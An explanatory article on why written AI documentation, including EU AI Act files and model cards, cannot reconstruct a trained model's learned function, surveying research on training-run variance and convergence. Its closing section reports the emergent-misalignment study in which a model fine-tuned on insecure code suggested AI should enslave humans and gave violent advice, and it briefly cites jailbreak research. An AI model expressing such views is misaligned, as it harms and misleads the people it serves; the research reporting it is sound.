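# Why Written Documentation Cannot Reconstruct What a Trained AI Model Learned

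## What does AI documentation record, and what would it mean to reconstruct a model from it?

AI documentation is what developers write about an AI model for people outside their team, such as customers, regulators, researchers and the public. It usually covers how they trained the model, what data they used, its intended uses and its test results. Most of it began as voluntary good practice, but the European Union now requires some of it by law, and authorities have been able to enforce that requirement since August 2026.

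Outsiders often read such a document to find out how the model will behave, for example whether a hiring tool marks down applicants with a gap in their CV, or whether a chatbot will give out dangerous instructions if someone asks in an unusual way. Whether the document contains the answer depends a good deal on how the model came to behave as it does, and on whether anybody wrote that behaviour down.

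### How training produces a model

A modern AI model is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Engineers choose the layout of the calculation, called the architecture, but not the weights.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, a template for describing general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, includes a three-sentence sample answer describing the usual training procedure. In it, the developers set the weights at random, then train the model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, going through it once. They then train it on a dataset of human preferences, going through that ten times, to make its answers more useful and closer to human values.

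Each adjustment works like this. The model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next word. A formula called the loss turns the result into a single number: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. If the model gave that word a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69; if it gave it 1%, the loss is about 4.6. Calculus then yields, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. The training program moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

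new weights = old weights − step size × gradient,

and repeats this with the next batch of text, over and over, until the developers stop it. (Adam, the method in the sample answer, is a common variant that tunes the step size for each weight separately.)

The engineers in this loop write the loss formula, collect the data and pick the step size, but nobody writes a rule about grammar, geography or CVs. Whatever rules the finished model follows result from an enormous number of small corrections. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) make the same point about generative AI in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, tracing its properties to complex interactions rather than explicit programming. They give this as one reason legal compliance is harder to establish.

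When training ends, the weights stop changing and the model computes one fixed mathematical function. Its output for an input x is f_θ(x), where θ stands for the weights. The learned function is f_θ over every possible input, including inputs nobody has tried. A language model's output is a list of probabilities for the next word. The software around the model picks words at random according to those probabilities, so an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question.

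There are too many possible inputs to list. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces has about 10^470 possible inputs that are 100 pieces long, and training and testing together cover almost none of them. Writing down the learned function would therefore require a rule that is much shorter than the list and still gives the model's output for every input.

A model's mechanism, meaning the internal steps by which it gets from input to output, is distinct from the function it computes. One program can sum the whole numbers from 1 to n by adding them in turn, while another works out n(n+1)/2. Both compute the same function, so no one could tell them apart from their answers alone. The difficulty is greater in a neural network, because a person can have every weight and run every multiplication and still lack a usable description of what the steps amount to. The European Commission's *AI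 Act* page lists among the reasons for the law that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether, for example, a job applicant was treated unfairly.

The file of weights specifies the learned function completely, but it is meant for a computer to run. Someone who read every number in a model with 70 billion weights would not learn how it treats a CV. The file is therefore not documentation in the ordinary sense, which means text, tables and figures for human readers.

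### The main kinds of documentation

*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) reviews several standard documentation formats that came out of research papers. Gebru and others proposed datasheets for datasets, which consist of set questions about a dataset's purpose, composition, collection, distribution and upkeep. Model cards, proposed by Mitchell and others in 2019, give a model's intended use, its limitations and a concise report of its performance in different domains. Factsheets borrow from the declarations of conformity that suppliers issue for ordinary products, and add provenance, safety and security. System cards cover a whole product and how its parts fit together. AI companies now use the name "system card" for the long reports, heavy on safety testing, that they publish with new models.

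Lucaj and colleagues offer their own templates for documenting data, models and applications, and they want firms to freeze each version of a document so that people can later reconstruct past results. They tried the templates on a skin-tone dataset, a network that picks out human silhouettes in photos, and a video system for construction site safety. "Reconstruct" here only means tracing how a team arrived at a result it recorded.

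The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes some of this documentation mandatory and provides for two separate files. One is for high-risk systems, such as those used for sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding on loans. Article 11 requires the provider to draw up this technical file, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the nine points it must cover. The file's legal purpose is to show that the system complies with the Act and to let authorities and certifying bodies check this.

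The other file is for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which carries the law as amended in July 2026, lists four duties for providers. They must keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, who see it on request and have powers to demand more than documents. They must give a smaller set of information to downstream providers, the firms that build products on the model. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Annex XI sets out what the technical documentation must contain. The *Annex XI* page from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that hosts the text of the Act, shows that one section applies to every provider and a second only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

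Only one of the two files is compulsory today. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the general-purpose duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Legislators postponed them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and that only one standard, on quality management, has come out. The contents of the high-risk file did not change. Annex IV remains the minimum in the amending law, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026),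 though smaller companies may use a simplified form.

Under Article 53, a provider need not draw up the technical documentation or the version for downstream providers if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and makes the weights, architecture and usage information public. This exemption does not cover models that carry systemic risk. In effect, the legislators accepted public weights as a substitute for most of the documentation.

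The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page describes a voluntary code that independent experts wrote to help providers comply. Its 21 listed signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not the transparency chapter, which contains the Model Documentation Form. Signatories keep each version of the completed form until ten years after the model's release, according to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws. The code encourages them to consider publishing the form but does not require it. Only the training summary is certain to be public, such as the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for its Apertus 1.5 model. Members of the public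 have to ask for the other information. *MÖVE* (2026), a project that assesses language models for the German public sector, turned the form's items into a list of questions about what developers disclose.

### Sorting the fields

Each field in Annex IV and the form describes the training recipe (architecture, data, objective, settings and order of steps), the intended use, the test results or the provider's procedures.

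| Group | Annex IV (high-risk systems) | Model Documentation Form (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Development steps; general logic; key design choices; what the system optimises for; architecture; computing resources; training data and labelling | Architecture; number of parameters; design; training process; reasons for choices; sources, selection, size and cleaning of data; training time, computation and energy |
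| Intended use | Purpose; hardware; user interface; instructions for use | Intended or prohibited uses; suitable systems; input and output types; licence; required hardware and software |
| Test results | Test procedures and data; accuracy, robustness and discrimination metrics; signed test reports; capabilities and limitations | No field |
| Process | Human oversight; cybersecurity; risk management; later changes; standards applied; monitoring after sale | Version number; release dates; distribution channels |

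Some placements are debatable. Annex IV's "capabilities and limitations", for example, could include a developer's expectations as well as its measurements.

The empty cell is surprising because, under Article 53, the documentation of a general-purpose model includes the results of its evaluation. But Annex XI lists evaluation results only in its section on systemic risk, and the code covers them in its safety and security chapter. A provider of an ordinary general-purpose model can therefore fill in the whole form without entering any test scores.

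The form is also short. The recommended lengths are 20 words for the architecture, 100 for the model's design, 400 for the training process and 200 for the reasons behind the main choices. With the data fields, the recommended total for design, training and data is about 2,100 words. A longer form would be easy to draw up, so the length matters only if a developer could usefully write more.

Point 2(b) of Annex IV is the field in the law that comes closest to calling for the learned function. Under it, a developer must describe the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system is designed to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters".

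For some systems, a developer can supply the general logic in full. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a 15-row table that assigns points for things like income and years at the same address, and refuses anyone who scores below 50. The table and the cutoff are the whole function, so anyone who has them can work out any applicant's result by hand. This is true even if the bank derived the points from data with a statistical method, so training alone does not prevent full documentation.

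Now suppose a company trains a neural network to score CVs. The company might write that a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) reads the CV and the job description and returns a score from 0 to 100, that it trained the model on past applications to predict which ones recruiters shortlisted, and that it chose this design because CVs vary so much in layout. This could all be accurate and useful to an inspector. But the same description would fit both a model that marks down career gaps and one that ignores them, because it covers the model's inputs, outputs and intended purpose rather than how the model arrives at a score.

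Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked through almost exactly this case with staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Their toolkit breaks the high-risk rules into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. One question under point 2(b) is what the system's target objective is, how the system computes it, and whether the provider can see the whole computation, including the parts that a third party's model performs. As evidence they suggest the third party's model card and a justification of the chosen metrics, such as ranking accuracy or calibration across groups. For an open model they add the scoring algorithms. So a hiring firm that builds on a closed model would answer the question about logic largely with someone else's documentation and a justification of its own metrics, which is probably the best it can do.

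Such a firm also sees less than the regulator does. The European Commission's form marks the model's design, the training process and the reasons for design choices as information for the authorities but not for downstream providers. Punzi and colleagues regard this as a serious gap, since the downstream firm is legally responsible for the finished product. More disclosure would narrow the gap, but it would mostly give the firm more detail about how the model was made.

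"The relevance of the different parameters" is harder to interpret. If "parameters" means weights, a literal answer would have to cover billions of them. The drafters more likely meant training settings or the factors that feed into a decision. The phrase also appears in the form's field on the training process, where the sample answer doesn't mention individual weights.

Some read these fields more broadly. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, define the form as one that describes "all the details about how the GPAI works" (GPAI being general-purpose AI). But their examples are the training process, computational resources and energy consumption, which concern how developers made the model. The difference between how a model was made and how it works matters a great deal for a trained network, though it would hardly matter in most engineering, where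 the people who make a thing usually design how it works.

### Three senses of "reconstruct"

People who hope to reconstruct a model from its documents may have any of three aims in mind.

Rebuilding a model means making another one that behaves the same. Documentation can come quite close to supporting this, at least as far as the training method is concerned. When Swisscom (2025), the Swiss telecoms company, announced the original Apertus, it said that the research team had published documentation and source code for the training process, and it promised that the process would be fully reproducible. This does not settle whether a second run would produce a model with the same learned function.

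Predicting a model's behavior means saying what it will do on new inputs, and some predictions are more specific than others. A document may support the prediction that the model will be right on about nine in ten cases like the test cases, without helping to predict whether it will score one particular applicant below another. Regulators mostly need prediction, since they have to judge harm before it happens.

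Explaining a model means describing the mechanism that produces its outputs. Rejected applicants have an interest in such an explanation. Punzi and colleagues note that Article 86 of the Act requires a firm using a high-risk system to be able to give affected people a meaningful account of the main elements of a decision.

Someone who can rebuild a model, predict its behaviour or explain it cannot necessarily do the other two. A person who has rebuilt a model can predict its behaviour by running it, without being able to explain it. A person can predict a great deal about a thermostat without being able to build one. A complete explanation would also allow prediction, but explanations of large networks tend to be partial, and a partial one may fail on exactly the input that matters. Anyone who claims that documents "cannot reconstruct" a model therefore needs to specify which of the three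 they mean, because evidence that documents are not enough to rebuild a model does not automatically show that they are not enough to predict its behaviour.

Outsiders can also learn about a model without relying on what its developers write. Query access, or black-box access, only lets them send the model inputs and see its outputs. Weight access, or white-box access, lets them read and run the weights, record the model's internal activity, and alter or retrain it. The form has a field where providers state the level of access each distribution channel gives.

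### The argument in four premises

The case against reconstructing a model from documents runs as follows.

1. Documents record the recipe and the test results, along with the intended use and the provider's procedures.
2. The recipe does not tell a reader which function the model learned.
3. The test results do not tell a reader either.
4. The developers hold no fuller account of the function that they could write down.

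If all four premises hold, the missing description does not exist anywhere, so better documentation will not supply it. Each premise needs to be tested separately.

Reading the legal texts is largely enough to check the first claim, and the sorting above supports it for anything as complicated as a neural network. The loan table is an exception, so the argument covers only models whose learned function has no known short description.

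A training recipe could fail to reconstruct what a model learned in two ways. It might not determine the function the model computes, so that two runs that follow it faithfully produce models that behave differently. Or it might determine the function without telling a reader what it is, just as "the ten-billionth digit of pi" specifies one digit that most people couldn't name. Researchers can test the first possibility by repeating training runs, and the second by having people or programs try to forecast a model's behaviour from its training data.

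The third premise depends largely on how far results on a sample of inputs carry over to the rest, and on whether a model behaves the same when it is being tested. The second and third premises also leave a gap, since a reader might learn something from a recipe and test results together that they couldn't learn from either alone.

The fourth premise matters most for policy. If developers were withholding a fuller account, legislators could fix the problem by adding a field to the documentation form.

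## Does a full account of the training determine what the model learns?

The case against documentation depends on the claim that a reader cannot determine from a training recipe which function the model learned. The quickest argument for this claim uses only the sizes of two files.

### Counting the models a document could describe

Alibaba's open-weight language model Qwen3-32B has about 33 billion weights, which take up roughly 65 GB at 16 bits each. A 300-page technical file holds about 1 MB of text, so the model is about 65,000 times larger.

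An n-bit document has at most 2^n possible versions, so it can identify at most 2^n different models, whatever shorthand its writer and reader agree on in advance. A 300-page document is about one megabyte, or 8 million bits, while the model's 33 billion weights take up 65 GB, or about 520 billion bits. Almost all possible settings of those weights therefore have no 300-page description.

The arithmetic is right for weights picked at random, but released models have trained weights. Similarly, most strings of a million digits have no short description, but a string of a million sevens does. Counting weight settings also overstates the number of distinct functions, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the file but none of the outputs. The neurons in a layer of 1,000 can be ordered in more than 10^2,500 ways.

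Training is also a procedure that someone can write down. The Kolmogorov complexity of a file, K, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A training run is a program that outputs a file of weights, so it sets an upper limit:

K(weights) ≤ length of code + length of data + length of seed + c.

The random seed is a number that determines the random parts of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The constant c depends on the programming language.

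The data term is usually enormous. The Pile, a public collection of English text that researchers often use for training, comes to about 800 GB. But a reader who can download the data needs only the remaining terms:

K(weights, given the data) ≤ length of code + length of seed + c.

Excluding standard libraries, the code for a training run fits in a few megabytes, and a random seed takes a few bytes. A document not much longer than an ordinary technical file, with a link to the dataset, could therefore identify one specific 65 GB model.

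The size argument applies to a prose description of a training recipe, but not to the recipe itself. If a developer writes in the European Commission's form that the team removed duplicates and low-quality pages, thousands of possible filtering programs fit that description, and each would leave different data and lead to different weights.

Some developers publish their training recipe, as EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, did for its Pythia models and the Allen Institute for AI did for its OLMo models. According to *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the Pythia release covers ten models of 14 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the Pile, with detailed settings and 154 saved copies of each model from different points in its training. That was enough for van der Wal and colleagues to train 45 more models with the same code, settings and data, changing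 only the seed.

Someone who reruns such a recipe gets a file of weights that they could have downloaded for much less money. They can run the model, but they are no closer to explaining how it treats CVs, because the code contains instructions for adjusting weights and nothing about CVs.

Even rebuilding the model takes more than the data, code and seed, because the bound applies only to a program that gives the same output every time. Computers round long numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, (10^20 − 10^20) + 1 comes to 1, but 10^20 + (−10^20 + 1) comes to 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding. The graphics processors (GPUs) that train large models add up thousands of partial results in an order that can vary from run to run. A rounding difference in one step slightly changes the gradient and therefore the weights, which affects every later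 step.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating a model's pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general data) from the same seed produces models that correlate with the original only slightly more than models from a different seed do. Engineers can avoid this by forcing a fixed order of operations and keeping the same hardware and software, though this usually slows training. A training recipe therefore determines the weights only if it also specifies the order of operations, the hardware and the software.

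Very little randomness seems to be enough to change the result of a training run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a language model of 300 million weights five times with new starting weights, five times with a new data order, and five times with both. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 with new starting weights, 0.0072 with a new data order, and 0.0082 with both. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but changing both produced barely more variation than changing either one alone.

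### What the data leave open

Training runs on the same data can produce different models because the data do not settle every case. Suppose a function takes ten yes/no facts about a job applicant and returns "accept" or "reject". There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible applicants. A developer trains a model on 800 of them and tests it on another 200, and the model gets all 1,000 right. Each of the remaining 24 could be accepted or rejected, so 2^24 = 16,777,216 functions agree with every case seen. A document that gave the data and the perfect test score would fit all of these functions equally well.

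The 1,000 known cases rule out all but one in 2^1,000 of the functions that were possible at the start. But this example is generous, because the developer has seen 98% of all possible inputs. For a language model, the share is close to zero.

The 16.8 million functions are far from equally likely, though. Every learning method has inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies that make it more likely to learn some functions than others. Neural networks start with small random weights that change gradually during training, and they tend to learn fairly simple functions.

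Such a preference can have a very strong effect. For example, a method might halve a function's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. If the rule "accept if at least six answers are yes" fits all 1,000 cases, a function that follows this rule except for one unchecked applicant takes about ten more bits to describe, because the description has to say which applicant. It is therefore about 1,000 times less likely than the plain rule. There are 24 such functions, 276 with two exceptions, and so on up to 24 exceptions. Even counting all of them, the plain rule has a probability of 1/(1 + 2^−10)^24, or about 98%.

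This is a fair reply to anyone who quotes the 16.8 million as a measure of real uncertainty, and nobody could learn from examples without some such preference. But the preference works against arbitrary exceptions, and it helps much less when two equally simple rules fit the data. Suppose that in the developer's records everyone with a degree had an unbroken career, and everyone without a degree had a gap. Half of the 1,024 combinations then never occur. "Accept people with a degree" and "accept people with an unbroken career" fit the records equally well and are about equally short, so a preference for short rules cannot decide between them, though a small accident of the training run might.

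Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, describe the same problem in image recognition. If the birds in a set of training photos appear in natural surroundings and the cars in cities, a network can get the labels right by recognising the background. To get models that solved the same task in different ways, they trained several networks on the same questions about photographs and added a penalty to the loss whenever two networks were sensitive to the same changes in the input. This produced three models that gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data while relying on different parts of the picture. They conclude that a good score on familiar data does not justify choosing a model for unfamiliar data without further assumptions.

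### One recipe, many behaviours

Teney and colleagues had to force their networks to differ, but D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that changing the random seed can be enough. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data.

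Researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test, the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in a chosen way. On heavily pixelated photos, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's rank on the ordinary test barely predicted its rank on the pixelated photos. On photos of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, two of the networks gave different answers 51% of the time on average, compared with 16% on the ordinary test. When the researchers changed the brightness of the photos, the networks varied less than on the pixelated photos, with a standard deviation of only 0.3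 points.

This design tests whether unrepresentative training photos alone explain why models fail on new data. If so, all 50 networks should have failed in the same way. They failed by different amounts, so the photos can't be the only cause.

D'Amour and colleagues found something similar in medical systems. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, varying only some random starting weights in the last stage of training, so the technical file for each would have been essentially the same. The networks differed more on photos from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test. Ten networks that classified skin conditions also varied more within some skin types than overall, though sampling noise could explain most of that, and the difference seemed systematic for only one type (p = 0.03).

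McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found a starker case in language. They fine-tuned BERT, a Google language model from 2018, 100 times, each time training it further on a smaller dataset to decide whether one sentence implies another. All 100 runs began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the small final layer that turns BERT's output into an answer.

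On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. A second test included pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The lowest-scoring models behaved as if one sentence implied another whenever the two shared the same words. The models were reasonably consistent in five of the second test's six main categories, so the training recipe determined much of their behavior, but not whether they took account of who did what to whom.

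The 100 models seem to have found two kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a 2022 result by Juneja and others, who showed that the runs that use grammar and the runs that match words lie in separate basins of the loss. Basins are regions of good weight settings with worse settings between them, so once a run is in one basin, further small corrections are unlikely to take it to the other.

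Training runs can also produce networks that compute the same function by different mechanisms. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, as a clock face does with 12. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs of numbers, so researchers can check the learned function on every input, which few tasks allow. The networks the team compared got every held-out sum right.

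Both of the main mechanisms they describe first place the numbers 0 to 58 around a circle. In the "Clock", the network adds the two angles, just as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In the "Pizza", it takes the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the midpoint's position gives the answer. The Pizza is unreliable when two numbers lie almost opposite each other, because their midpoint then falls near the centre, where all the lines meet. Networks compensate by using several circles on which the numbers come in different orders. One Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers cut it down to a single circle, and 91.4% with three circles.

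Which mechanism a network learned depended mainly on the recipe. Stronger attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input, favoured the Clock, and wider layers favoured the Pizza. This counts somewhat against the claim that documentation cannot reconstruct what a model learned, since a reader who knew the architecture could have made a good guess at the mechanism. But that guess was possible only because Zhong and colleagues had already analysed the inner workings of many trained networks. About two-thirds of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in some other way, for example along a line, and the team left most of these for later study.

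McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) doubt that the Clock and the Pizza differ in any deep way. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that all these networks use the same abstract algorithm. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles, and the network's answer is the number that belongs to all the active groups. The researchers compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that run the same search method with different data structures. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), the group examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The internal values formed the same flat disc in both, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation.

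If they are right, the best-known example of networks that learn different mechanisms for the same task is much weaker than it looked. Chance would still partly determine which circles a network uses. Agreement among very small networks on a problem with one exact answer also may not carry over to language, where many answers are acceptable.

### The case that models converge

James Betker set out the opposite view in *the it in ai models is the dataset* (2023), a post on his blog, Non_Interactive. After almost a year of training many generative models at OpenAI, he was struck by how similar the training runs were. He wrote that nearly all models with enough weights, trained for long enough on the same dataset, converge to the same point. Large image generators with quite different designs produced the same images. He concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing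 else", and that the architecture and other settings only affect how efficiently the model reaches that behaviour. On this view, the names ChatGPT and Claude refer to datasets rather than weights.

There is a good theoretical reason to expect something like this. A language model's average loss splits into two parts:

loss = E + KL(p ‖ q).

Here p stands for the true probabilities of the next word, and q for the model's. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between p and q and is zero only when the two are equal. Training lowers the loss, so all perfectly trained models would end with q = p and give the same probabilities, whatever their architecture or seed. On this view, BERT's runs in the older seed studies diverged on sentences about doctors and lawyers because the fine-tuning data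 contained too few sentences of that kind, and a large enough dataset would contain plenty.

A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes internally for a given input. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even between networks trained on images and networks trained on text, because they are all approximating the same reality.

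Part of the apparent similarity between networks came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that on many common measures, wider networks score as more similar even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks do too, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the inputs, so that the two networks' representations no longer belonged to the same items, and counting only the similarity beyond what shuffled pairs produced. The trend towards overall similarity then largely disappeared. Networks still increasingly agreed on which inputs are most alike, but not on how far apart they are.

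Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for the choice of the best layer can itself remove the growth in similarity, and they regard overall convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that kept their trend differ in more than one respect from those that lost it, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

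Even clear confirmation of the hypothesis would not be enough to predict how a model will behave, because two networks can agree on which sentences are alike and still answer a question about them differently. The theoretical argument is also limited, as the job-applicant example shows, because the loss only penalises a gap between p and q on text that appears in the data. It does not make two models agree about combinations that never occur.

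### Which differences shrink as models grow

Training the same language model repeatedly tests convergence more directly than comparing models' internals. Van der Wal and colleagues compared runs from ten random seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average scores were stable, and only two of the 50 runs stood out. Both were at the largest size and had sudden jumps in the loss during training. The models' internal representations of features such as parts of speech also stayed similar across seeds.

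The models' individual answers matched much less closely. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and it settled at about 0.5. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, they would agree on 25% of questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean they agreed on 62.5%. Ten firms that trained such a model from the same recipe could publish the same documents and nearly the same scores, even though their models often picked different answers. Models this small probably guess a lot, which may explain some of the disagreement.

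Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five of the seeds through training and compared their probabilities for the next word piece. The models first grew more alike as they learned how common each word is, then moved sharply apart as they began to use context, and then slowly drew together again. The loss fell throughout, so the models were getting better at predicting text even while they were growing less alike. The larger models drew together faster, and the smallest ended up about as far apart as they had started.

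The models largely agreed about frequent words and function words such as "the", but continued to disagree about rare words, nouns, verbs and adjectives. They disagreed more about rare words at the end of training than at the start.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures how disagreement between training runs changes with model size. Disagreement here is how far each run's predictions are from the average of several runs. Across several families of models, it shrank in proportion to N^−γ, where N is the number of weights and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. A model ten times larger would show 37% less disagreement if γ is 0.2, but only 17% less if γ is 0.08.

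Their fitted exponents give the growth in size that would halve the disagreement. The table lists this growth for the families whose members differ only in seed, along with the growth that would halve the avoidable error, which is the part of the loss above E. All the figures are extrapolations from fitted curves, and those for error also depend on an estimate of E.

| Model family | Growth in weights that halves disagreement between seeds | Growth in weights that halves avoidable error |
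|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 32 times | 9 times |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 web text | 72 times | 15 times |
| DataDecide, trained on the Dolma text collection | 96 times | 17 times |
| Pythia | 150 times | 38 times |
| Small models that read one character at a time | 4,700 times | 69 times |

So Betker is right about the direction, but the pace is slow. Errors shrink faster than disagreement, so a growing share of the remaining mistakes is specific to the particular run. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues could test the effect of more data cleanly only in the character-level models, where disagreement changed little with further training text after an early phase. This counts somewhat against the idea that models converge if developers train them for long enough.

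Runs of the same recipe also disagreed more on harder words and on specialised text such as chess games, chemical formulas and mathematical proofs written for a computer. The formula for the loss would lead us to expect this, because common phrases appear so often in training that handling them badly raises the total loss a lot, while handling a rare phrase badly barely changes it. This is unfortunate for anyone worried about how a hiring model treats an unusual career, because the runs differ most on unusual cases.

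Sharing part of a training run makes models more alike. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had two runs share the first half of training and then continue separately, the fitted curve implied about 63% less disagreement than between independent runs. Two products built on the same base model should therefore have more in common than two models that followed the same recipe. But a shared base model does not guarantee the same behaviour, since the BERT runs shared all of their pretraining and still behaved differently.

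Even in larger models, scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, sometimes differ between seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion word pieces. Scores varied greatly between seeds even when the data came in the same order, although one test, in which models choose a sensible ending for a passage, was fairly stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports steadier results at 3 billion weights. It tested whether a warm-up on artificial tasks improves later training, using three seeds for each approach. For every category of practical task, the effect went in the same direction in all three seeds. A smaller effect, on how well the model retrieved text word for word, was positive in two seeds and slightly negative in the third.

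Fine-tuning, which many firms use to adapt a model to their own product, can be less stable than pretraining, and a larger model does not always help. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each and found that the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 points for the larger. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds, after its researchers realised that they had been comparing recipes using single runs. The variation between these runs was roughly twice the sampling error of their 1,000-question benchmark, which is about ±3.4 points. The paper compares the earlier practice to reporting differences finer than a ruler can measure. A technical file that gives one score from one run has the same weakness, even if every number in it is accurate.

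It is unclear how far this applies to the largest commercial models, because a second training run costs about as much as the first and companies have little reason to pay for one just to see how it differs. Judging from smaller models, two runs of the same frontier recipe would probably have nearly the same average scores and similar everyday behaviour, but would still differ on rare inputs and on inputs unlike the training data. Outsiders who want the details of one particular model therefore have a reason to ask for access to it.

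Betker's view could still turn out to be right at sizes nobody has tested. The dataset would then determine almost everything the model does, and documentation of architecture, settings and seeds would hardly matter. But a dataset of several hundred gigabytes does not come with a list of the behaviours it will produce, and even a small part of it can have surprising effects. An outsider with the whole dataset would still have to predict what a model trained on it would do with a CV.

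## Can a reader tell from the training data what the model learned?

Public descriptions of training data tend to be short. The one in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is less than a page long. It lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. It also mentions steps such as removing duplicates and describes how the company's web crawler treats site owners' instructions. The European form asks for more detail of the same kind.

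One way to test how well a description of a dataset predicts what a model will learn is to imagine the most accurate description anyone could write, ask how a reader would expect a model trained on that dataset to behave, and compare that with how the model does behave. The clearest comparisons come from fine-tuning experiments, because their datasets are small enough for a person to read in full.

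### Insecure code and villains

Jan Betley and colleagues published the best-known case in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding tasks so that it would write code with security holes, according to Nature Asia's press release on the paper, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). An accurate description of the training data might be "6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer that contains a security flaw".

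A reader would expect the resulting model to write insecure code, and it did so over 80% of the time, whereas the original model rarely did. But the new model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. The researchers picked these questions, so the 20% isn't an estimate for everyday use. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, the model suggested that AI should enslave humans, and it sometimes gave bad or violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, and they also found it in other models, including one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

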